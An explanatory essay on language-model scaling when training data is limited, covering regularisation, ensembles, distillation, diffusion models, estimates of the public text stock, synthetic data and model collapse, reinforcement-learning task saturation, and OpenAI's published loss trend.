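The 3.43 is extrapolated from a curve fitted to four model sizes, because nobody can train an infinitely large model. If the exponent were exactly 1, two sizes would be enough to estimate the limit. Doubling the model size would halve the gap between the loss and the limit, so the remaining gap would equal the drop in loss from doubling. On the fitted curve, the loss drops by 0.087 between 300 million and 600 million parameters, from 3.601 to 3.514. Subtracting another 0.087 gives 3.427.

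If the exponent were 0.35, the remaining distance to the limit would be 3.6 times the drop, and the limit would be about 3.20. Telling the two exponents apart requires a third model size, and even at 1.4 billion parameters the predictions differ by only 0.03.

This makes the largest model very influential, and its shape is unusual. It has 16 layers, while the smaller 600-million-parameter model has 24, because the team used preset designs. Kim and colleagues doubt that this is a serious problem once weight decay is tuned. If the shape did raise the loss, the fitted curve flattens too early and the true limit is below 3.43. Refitting the curve with other random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but those runs used the same shapes, so they could not show whether shape affected the result.

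The ensemble curve is more reliable, because a fit to ensembles of up to four models was almost the same as a fit to ensembles of up to eight. The 3.17 figure is the least reliable, because it is extrapolated from other extrapolations and the team did not test how much it varies between seeds. They advise readers to treat all these limits as rough estimates.

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five model sizes on 100 million to 400 million tokens, also with strong, tuned weight decay. Like Videau and colleagues, they found that the effects of model size and data are not fully independent. A formula that lets the two interact had a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the additive formula. On Kim's runs, the error was 0.008 with the interaction and 0.040 without it.

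Under this formula, the loss of an infinitely large model trained on *U* billion unique tokens is

$$L_\infty(U) = 0.306 + \frac{2.249}{U^{0.125}}$$

This floor falls from 3.31 to 3.06 when the text doubles from 100 million to 200 million tokens. With unlimited text it would fall to 0.31, whereas Kim's fits put that limit near 1.9. The two teams' losses aren't directly comparable, but differences in test text or tokenizers are far too small to explain the gap. Runs of this size can give a reasonable estimate of the floor for a given method and a few hundred million tokens, but they can't determine the irreducible loss.

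### Putting the gain into a small model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times the compute of running one. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of "teacher" models, can avoid most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each and mixed it with the original text in a ratio of nine to one. A 300-million-parameter student trained on the mixture reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

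Distillation even worked with a single teacher of the same size as the student. The student reached a loss of 3.43, which the weight-decay recipe was predicted to reach only with an infinitely large model. All the information about language still came from the same 200 million tokens. But the student had to train on the original text as well as the text the teacher generated. In a comparison where the teacher's loss was 3.71, a student trained only on generated text did worse, at 4.07.

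The improvements carried over to practical tests. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average across three sets of multiple-choice questions. The team also continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained for four passes over 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The ensemble processed more tokens, about 128 billion, and part of its gain came from smaller training batches. Stronger weight decay did not help in this continued training, so the best method for scarce data depends on the kind of training.

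### A contest with no compute limit

The research company Q Labs runs an open contest on this problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they like, and the lowest loss wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that by March 2026 an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) build such an ensemble with less compute. They raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly during a run and save a model at each low point, so they don't have to train every member from scratch. After a warm-up, each new model also learns from the predictions of the one saved before it. They then use a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each model gets.

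The last column of the table shows how much text an ordinary model would need to reach each loss, according to the contest's reference curve. The first two rows are ordinary runs that the paper also reports.

| Method, using 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Equivalent text (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 0.23 billion |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 0.40 billion |
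| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 1.00 billion |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 1.20 billion |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | 1.29 billion |

Mandal and colleagues describe the last result as 12.9 times the data efficiency of the reference models. But four ordinary passes with the contest's model already count as a factor of 4 on this scale, so the more elaborate methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.2.

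The gains also shrink as the number of passes grows. Going from 256 to 960 passes takes almost four times the compute but adds the equivalent of only 90 million tokens. Under the 6*ND* rule, the longer run took about 10²¹ FLOP, and it actually took more because some layers run five times per token. With plenty of text, a balanced run on 10²¹ FLOP would read nearly 60 billion tokens. Compute can replace some of the missing text, but at this point it does so very inefficiently.

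### Different prediction tasks from the same text

The methods described so far still train models to predict the next token. Diffusion language models are trained on a different task, which lets them learn more from repeated text, at least under standard settings.

The six words "The kettle is on the stove" give a standard (autoregressive) language model six prediction tasks, the same six on every pass. For a masked diffusion model, the training program picks a random fraction and hides roughly that share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. It may have to predict any of the six words from any selection of the other five, which makes 6 × 2⁵, or 192, tasks. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the same pattern of gaps will almost never repeat. To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

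*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 standard autoregressive models, trained on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. After a balanced single pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model was hardly better than guessing, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07 for the standard model. With more passes, the best diffusion model overtook the best standard model, reaching 3.55 after 500 passes against 3.71 after 50, and it showed no sign of overfitting.

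The researchers fitted the effective-data formula to both diffusion models and standard ones. The decay constant was about 500 for diffusion models, which would limit effective data to about 500 times the unique text. For standard models it was about 31, which would make the limit about 32 times. The fit for standard models was much worse, probably because many of them overfitted.

The compute at which diffusion overtakes the standard model followed

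$$C_{\text{crit}} \approx 190\,U^{2.17}$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens this is about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a trillion tokens it would be about 2 × 10²⁸, some 200 times the 10²⁶ that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below. The second figure extrapolates to 10,000 times more text than the largest dataset behind the fit, so it could be badly wrong. It does suggest that developers with trillions of tokens have had no reason to switch.

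To find the cause, the researchers changed how they trained standard models. Training on 16 different orderings of each sequence brought the loss close to that of diffusion models, but randomly hiding input tokens or switching off parts of the attention mechanism didn't help. This supports the idea that the variety of tasks makes repeated text more useful.

### Whether diffusion beats a well-regularised model

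Both kinds of model in that comparison used a weight decay of 0.1, the strength that had failed in Kim's experiments. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that standard models used data more efficiently as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. By contrast, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) concluded that other forms of regularisation, noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), help standard models but can't close the gap.

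Xu and colleagues tested the explanation directly by giving both kinds strong weight decay. These are their results for 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Standard model | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of diffusion's advantage disappeared, and the results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The loss reported for diffusion is an upper bound, because the exact value is impractical to calculate. Diffusion was therefore better with weak regularisation, where even its upper bound was below the standard model's loss, but it is unclear which model is better with strong regularisation. The team tuned weight decay for the standard model and reused it for diffusion, so diffusion might improve with its own tuning.

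*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also warns against comparing the two losses directly. In its test on 50 million tokens of children's stories, the standard model began overfitting by about 4.6 passes through the data, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped after 6.6 passes. This fits the earlier evidence that diffusion tolerates more repetition, but it doesn't show which method would perform better if both used their best settings.

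Random masking may still help a little. Xu and colleagues kept the standard model and its strong weight decay, and trained it to predict the next token from both the original text and a partly hidden copy. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking had the same effect as increasing the unique text by a factor of about 1.3. This is a far smaller gain than the decay constants of 500 and 31 suggested, so most of the difference between those constants probably came from a poorly regularised baseline.

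### Rotating molecules

In some fields, researchers can create new training examples that are guaranteed to be correct. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A program can therefore make any number of new examples from one by rotating it, without another slow quantum-mechanical calculation. This is called data augmentation.

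Their full dataset had 34 million molecules. They trained a general-purpose network on 1% of it for 100 passes, the same number of examples as one pass over the full dataset. Without augmentation, the loss at first followed a power law in compute, then deviated from it as the network overfitted. With augmentation, the loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.14, the same as for a single pass over the full dataset. Over this range, augmented repeats improved the network as much as new molecules did.

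The researchers also tested a network whose design builds in the effects of rotation. It needed no augmentation, and its error kept following a much steeper power law, with an exponent of about 0.40, through all 100 passes. Halving the error takes over 100 times the compute with the first network and less than 6 times with the second.

Text has no equally reliable symmetry. Reordering or paraphrasing a sentence can change its meaning, and hiding words only removes information. Both of the successful methods for molecules also relied on the researchers' knowledge of physics, which the dataset didn't contain. Even so, a power law that breaks when data is repeated can recover without new measurements, so the break alone doesn't prove that the data is exhausted.

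### What counts as the same method

A defender of the classical law can accept all these results. Each method on its own still showed shrinking gains, and switching from weak to strong weight decay is a change of method, like adopting the Norfolk rotation.

The objection is that a law that holds only for a fixed method is a poor guide to what more compute can achieve. A developer with a thousand times more compute than a balanced run needs has no reason to keep settings chosen for a single pass over the data. Economists usually define a production function as the most output that known techniques can get from given inputs, so choosing among those techniques is part of using the inputs well. Farmers with many workers per acre, for instance, can transplant seedlings by hand. Weight decay, ensembles and distillation are older than today's language models, and Kim and colleagues point out that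 researchers relied on such techniques when datasets were small. On this view, the standard recipe's loss of 3.75 was not the lowest achievable with 200 million tokens.

If *L<sub>m</sub>* is the loss with method *m*, the best loss from known methods is

$$L^*(C,U) = \min_m L_m(C,U)$$

As compute grows, this minimum can keep falling after any single method has flattened, because the developer can switch to one that uses more compute. The second reading is therefore the better guide to what a developer can achieve. But if the list of known methods is finite and each has a floor, the minimum can't fall below the lowest of those floors. For 200 million tokens, Kim's rough estimate of 3.17 may be that lowest floor. If so, getting below it would take a new method, and the classical law doesn't predict how often researchers will find one.

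Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute quadruples each year while web text grows by 3%. Balanced scaling would need the text to double each year. If their 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency held for the largest models, it would cover about 2.4 years of that doubling. After that, researchers would have to double data efficiency again roughly every year.

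## Whether data is fixed in practice

A stock of web text that grows by only 3% a year is close to fixed. But developers have not yet used all the good text on the web, and they can train on private text, images and model-generated text. The experiments with a fixed dataset describe real training runs only if these sources run short.

### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of the stock of public human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024 for the research group Epoch AI. They started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the median to 510 trillion, with a 95%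 interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10–40% of it after removing duplicates, and that repeating the usable text could multiply its effective size by up to five. With values near the middle of these ranges, 510 trillion tokens leave about 100 trillion usable ones, and training on those three or four times gives 300 to 400 trillion effective tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a shorter account of the same study, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Roughly two-thirds of this best-known figure for the text stock therefore comes from repeated text.

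To estimate when developers will have used all of it, the researchers averaged two projections of demand. One continues the past growth of training sets, about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from projected compute and assumes balanced training at 20 tokens per parameter. Since *N* is then *D*/20, the rule *C* = 6*ND* gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. The median forecast for reaching this point is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date would be earlier if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than balanced scaling calls for, to make it cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date to 2027.

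The 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated that there were only about 10 trillion such tokens, assuming that about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could be trained on the same text several times, which raised it another two to five times. The predicted date moved back four years because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text, while the web itself had hardly changed.

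Writers in 2026 still rely on the 2024 figures. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that good public text could run out within six years. Silicon Canals interprets the same estimate as a forecast of diminishing novelty, because extra passes over the same text add no new human observations.

### How fast training sets have grown

Under balanced scaling, data grows with the square root of compute. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), so data would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

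For a long time datasets grew faster than that. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and Epoch AI's own database gives 3.7. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as relayed in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), has them doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. Part of this growth was catching up. GPT-3 had only about two tokens per parameter, so after the 2022 result developers had to add text faster than balance alone would require, and then they began to overtrain.

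The record since then looks different. The table gives token counts that developers have disclosed, with compute from the 6*ND* rule.

| Model | Year | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | 38 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,640 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
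| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 33.6 | 35 | 970 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

The Qwen3 and Llama counts come from Epoch AI's database, and the rest come from *Kimi K2* (2025), Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Epoch AI's database also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That number seems to have been calculated from compute, because dividing the listed 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives nearly the same number. If so, it would count compute used for reinforcement learning as if it had been used to train on text.

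Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 were more than twice the 15 trillion that Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. If the largest training set had then grown 2.2 times in a year, it would have reached about 80 trillion tokens by April 2026. The largest 2026 set in the table is less than half that size. Some of these counts include repeated text. Microsoft AI says its model was trained on some sources more than once, so its unique text is below 33.6 trillion tokens.

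All the runs after Llama 3.1 used far less compute than it did and had plenty of tokens for the size of their models, so they are not evidence that these developers ran out of text. Microsoft AI puts the balanced region for its architecture, which uses only a small part of the model for each token, at around 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. It trained the final model at nearly 1,000 to make it cheap to run. With the same text, it could have made the active part of the model five to ten times larger, using five to ten times the compute, before text became the scarcer input.

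Alibaba held data fixed while increasing model size in its Qwen3 family. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reports that the largest model has a trillion parameters and was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the smaller ones. The smaller models had so much text per parameter that keeping the data fixed probably hurt the largest model's performance only slightly.

The shortage should appear first in the largest runs, but the companies behind them rarely publish token counts. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites New York Times figures putting the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a balanced run of that size needs 58 trillion tokens. At Microsoft AI's ratio of 100 to 200, it needs 130 to 180 trillion, around half the effective stock. These token estimates are too high to the extent that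 the compute went into reinforcement learning. If the need for text then grows 2.2 times a year, it reaches 300 trillion tokens in about two years starting from the lowest estimate, and within about a year starting from the higher ones. That agrees fairly well with the 2024 forecast, though nobody outside the companies can check how much text they have.

Progress would not stop as soon as training data ran out. Epoch AI calculated that with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute would if model size and data grew in balance. After that, the gains would flatten out. This is the same kind of estimate as the multiple of 56 from the corrected Chinchilla constants.

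### Text and pictures outside the public web

If demand for data doubles each year, a source that multiplies the stock of data by *m* postpones exhaustion by log₂ *m* years, so even very large reserves delay it only briefly.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps another quadrillion. Adding these to the upper estimate for the indexed web gives three quadrillion, which would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will get most of the data from these platforms and apps, because users sent their messages without expecting anyone to train on them, the quality is probably low, and competing companies own different parts of it. Licensing works on a smaller scale. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI report training on licensed as well as public data, but neither gives the amounts.

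Images and video are a similar case. At 30 tokens for an image or a second of video, the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. If each were as useful as a text token, they would quadruple the raw stock of the indexed web and delay the exhaustion of data by two years. Developers have started to use them. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, about as many as the original model was trained on. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), joint training improved the model's handling of both text and images. The two-year figure depends on how many text tokens a video token can replace, which is still unclear.

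Paying people to write new text is slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At the same rate, one trillion tokens would take about 110,000 people a full year. Paid writing can make sense for a few million words by specialists on a subject that the web covers badly, but it can't supply enough text for general pretraining.

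### Filtering, and which text runs out first

Filtering can leave a developer with more useful data even though it removes tokens. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 versions of a web corpus and trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on them. Removing near-duplicates saved far more compute than the reduction in text would suggest. The best number of tokens per parameter differed by orders of magnitude between versions.

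They fitted the additive formula to each version and found that cleaning the text changed the exponents as well as the coefficients. The better corpus for a small training run may therefore be the worse one for a large run, and a floor calculated for "a trillion tokens" applies only to the corpus used to calculate it. Villalobos and colleagues had expected little from data selection because pruning a dataset helped less than tripling it. The two findings may not conflict, since a gain that is modest at one scale can matter more at another.

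Microsoft AI compared two data mixtures at realistic scale by training a model on each. Both models had 23 billion active parameters and trained on about 20 trillion tokens. One mixture gave extra weight to science and mathematics, and in small tests it did better on held-out scientific text. In the full runs it led at first, but the other mixture, about half of which was code, overtook it midway. The team attributes this to many near-duplicates in two scientific sources. These sources made up 11.8% of the losing mixture and 0.3% of the winning one. A large model would have learned early what they offered and gained little from the remaining near-duplicates.

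The mixtures differed in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis. It is plausible, though, and it suggests that the best data runs short first. The best sources are small, so a developer who favours them has to repeat them even while trillions of ordinary web tokens remain unused.

### Chinese text

Data also runs out at different times in different languages. According to figures Stan cites from the internet tracker W3Techs, 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, compared with 49% in English, 6% in Spanish and 5% in Japanese. Much Chinese writing is on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share it with outside developers, and publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work.

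If Chinese made up 1.3% of the effective stock, it would supply about 4 trillion tokens. Because balanced compute grows with the square of the data, a stock 77 times smaller supports a run with about 5,900 times less compute. A model trained only on Chinese would use up its text at around 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and several runs in the table were larger. The share of web content is only a rough guide to the share of tokens, but even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three, a Chinese-only model would already be short of text.

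No leading Chinese developer trains that way. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes Alibaba as saying that Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects, and DeepSeek put more multilingual text into V4. Recode China AI ranked GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at the time of its release. Text in other languages evidently replaces much of the missing Chinese, but it can't supply facts recorded only in Chinese. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to address such gaps with checked datasets, to be built by 2028, for fields such as manufacturing, health care and farming.

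### Rewriting text with a model

A developer can also have a language model produce training text, and volume is not an obstacle. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

The most common method, rephrasing, starts from a human document. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes two variants that Moonshot used. For factual text, a program splits the document into chunks, and a model rewrites them one after another so that the result stays coherent. For mathematics, the model turns the source into something like a student's notes. According to its own report, Moonshot wanted to get more out of the high-quality tokens it had.

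Rephrasing text should cause less overfitting than repeating it, because the facts stay the same while the wording changes, so training reinforces the facts. Moonshot tested this on Wikipedia text with an early version of K2. The model answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewrites.

In a broader comparison, Ardalani and colleagues had a model rewrite web documents as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They then trained models on each style alone and on mixtures with natural text that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. The mixtures consistently beat purely synthetic and purely natural text. The best proportion changed as models and compute grew, so a developer can't just copy it from a small experiment.

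Microsoft AI kept text written by language models out of pretraining and tried to remove it from its web data, because it wanted a model that learned from people rather than imitating other models. The model was competitive with others of similar size on mathematics and coding, so synthetic text is evidently not necessary when pretraining on 30 trillion tokens.

### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that errors build up when models are trained on model output. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shumailov and others, which found that doing this repeatedly makes the output more uniform and less realistic, an effect called model collapse.

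Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain village. A model learns that frequency exactly and writes 1,000 documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, in which case the name is lost to the second model and all its successors. If the name survives, its frequency may have changed, and the next model trains on a new random sample drawn at that frequency. After ten generations, the chance that the name has been lost is about 84%. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, while common words last much longer. The loss is faster if a model slightly favours typical sentences.

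The usual objection is that the example assumes the human text is thrown away. If every generation also trains on the original documents, it can still learn about the village from them, however badly the synthetic text has drifted. Villalobos and colleagues list several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Ardalani's experiments with mixtures also suggest that keeping human text helps, as does Kim's finding that a student model outperformed its teacher only when it also trained on the original text.

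This answers the objection for a developer who keeps a clean human corpus. It is less reassuring for future web text, where nobody labels what a model wrote. DeepSeek filters automatically generated pages out of its web data, and Microsoft AI tries to do the same. If the filters miss a lot of generated text, the web could grow while the supply of new human text barely increases.

### More data, or more compute on the same data

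The answer depends on where the rewriting model got its knowledge. Suppose it trained only on the stock *S* and then wrote new text *S*′. Let *W* stand for everything about language and the world that a model might learn. Information theory then gives

$$I(W;S') \le I(W;S)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a dataset can't add information about the world to it. Rephrasing of this kind is therefore compute spent on the same data, and belongs with the ensembles and weight decay of the previous section. It can still lower the loss, because no training method extracts everything the text contains.

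Rewriting training data takes a moderate amount of extra compute. A rewriter with *N*<sub>r</sub> parameters uses about 4*N*<sub>r</sub> operations to read a token and write its replacement, while training a model with *N* parameters on the result takes 6*N*. A 30-billion-parameter rewriter therefore adds a fifth to the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

If the rewriter was trained on text that the learner never sees, some information from that text reaches the learner indirectly, so the synthetic tokens are partly new data. When a small model gains a lot from text written by a much stronger one, the reason may be only that the stronger model was trained on more text. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to generate its data, so it may not see the same gain.

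A third kind of synthetic data comes with an outside check. AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself, with the rules determining the winner, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on computer-generated geometry problems. In these cases, compute produces examples that were not in any existing dataset, and the check filters out the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence for synthetic data strongest in such fields, but were unsure whether the results would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is harder.

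### Tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning also relies on an outside check, a grader that scores the model's attempts. The model generates its own training text, so there is no stock of documents to use up. The developer has to supply tasks and graders that score good answers above bad ones.

A fixed set of tasks also wears out. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train the specialist versions of V4, the program samples several attempts at a task and compares their scores with the group's average. If all of them succeed, or all fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing. With *k* attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance of this is

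$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

The chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 43% at a success rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. As the model improves, more of the compute goes to tasks it no longer learns from. Very hard tasks have the same problem, so the developer needs a steady supply of tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how the returns fall off in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train models on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on problems they had held back. The success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

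$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate, *A* the ceiling, *C<sub>mid</sub>* the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. With *B* = 1, ten times *C<sub>mid</sub>* gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%. A curve fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the rest well. Many details of the training method mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

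Microsoft AI reports that success rates on mathematics and programming rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps, with no sign of levelling off. This is compatible with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. A success rate also can't go above 100%, so the line has to bend eventually, and after that the developer needs harder tests as well as harder tasks.

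Developers can also spend compute on making tasks. Moonshot built a large pipeline to generate practice problems in software tool use for Kimi K2, and trained the model in both real and simulated environments. A program can often check the results of such tasks. But a person has to judge the quality of a legal argument or a research plan, and it is harder to get more of qualified people's time than to get more text.

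## What the record of frontier models shows when every input changes

Frontier developers rarely change one input at a time. They usually train a new model with more compute, different text and a revised method, so its published results combine the effects of all three.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code with high accuracy by fitting a curve to smaller models trained with the same method, some on as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But the curve probably doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because developers normally use a larger compute budget to train a larger model on more text. OpenAI has published losses for later models, but no comparable series with a constant method.

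### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models on the same held-out code. Base models have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These losses are much lower than those on web text in earlier examples because code is easier to predict.

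The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3, and the loss has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

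Cotra and Denain of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unnamed internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

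The range is wide partly because the earlier decline was irregular. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. A line that started at GPT-4 would therefore be flatter, and the fall in 2026 would look even faster by comparison.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau. A reader who had seen only the points up to GPT-5.2 could easily have concluded the opposite. Both conclusions are about progress over time, because this curve has dates on its horizontal axis. The scaling curves of 2020 and 2022 had compute there instead, and compute can grow a hundredfold in one year and not at all in another.

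### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI delayed its increase in compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that mostly public information accounts for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the computing capacity it had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for a large run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the default, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

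A backlog of unused methods can create a sharp bend in the curve even if research never speeds up. Suppose new methods could lower the loss by 0.05 in each of two years, but a company keeps releasing products built on an old base model. Its loss stays flat for two years, then falls by 0.10 when it trains a new one. Two fitted lines would show a standstill followed by a burst.

Research itself may also have accelerated. Mowshowitz thinks the new figures should make people more confident that AI progress is speeding up. He also quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency rather than to more compute. If the backlog explanation is right, the loss should return to a slower decline in 2027, once OpenAI has used the backlog up, whereas a lasting increase in the pace of research would keep the curve steep. Nine months of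 data are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code. A small test set makes each loss less certain. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would tend to shift all the losses together and wouldn't by itself produce a bend in 2026.

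The tokenizer is another possible problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. If a passage of code takes 100 tokens with the old tokenizer and 95 with the new one, a model with the old tokenizer and a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 91 on the passage. An equally good model with the new tokenizer has the same total loss over 95 tokens, or 0.96 per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors improved on GPT-4 by more than the plot shows, and the plateau is partly a result of the tokenizer change. This wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

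Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, which gives some support for using code as a test, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers of the open-weight models did.

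### Data that would separate the explanations

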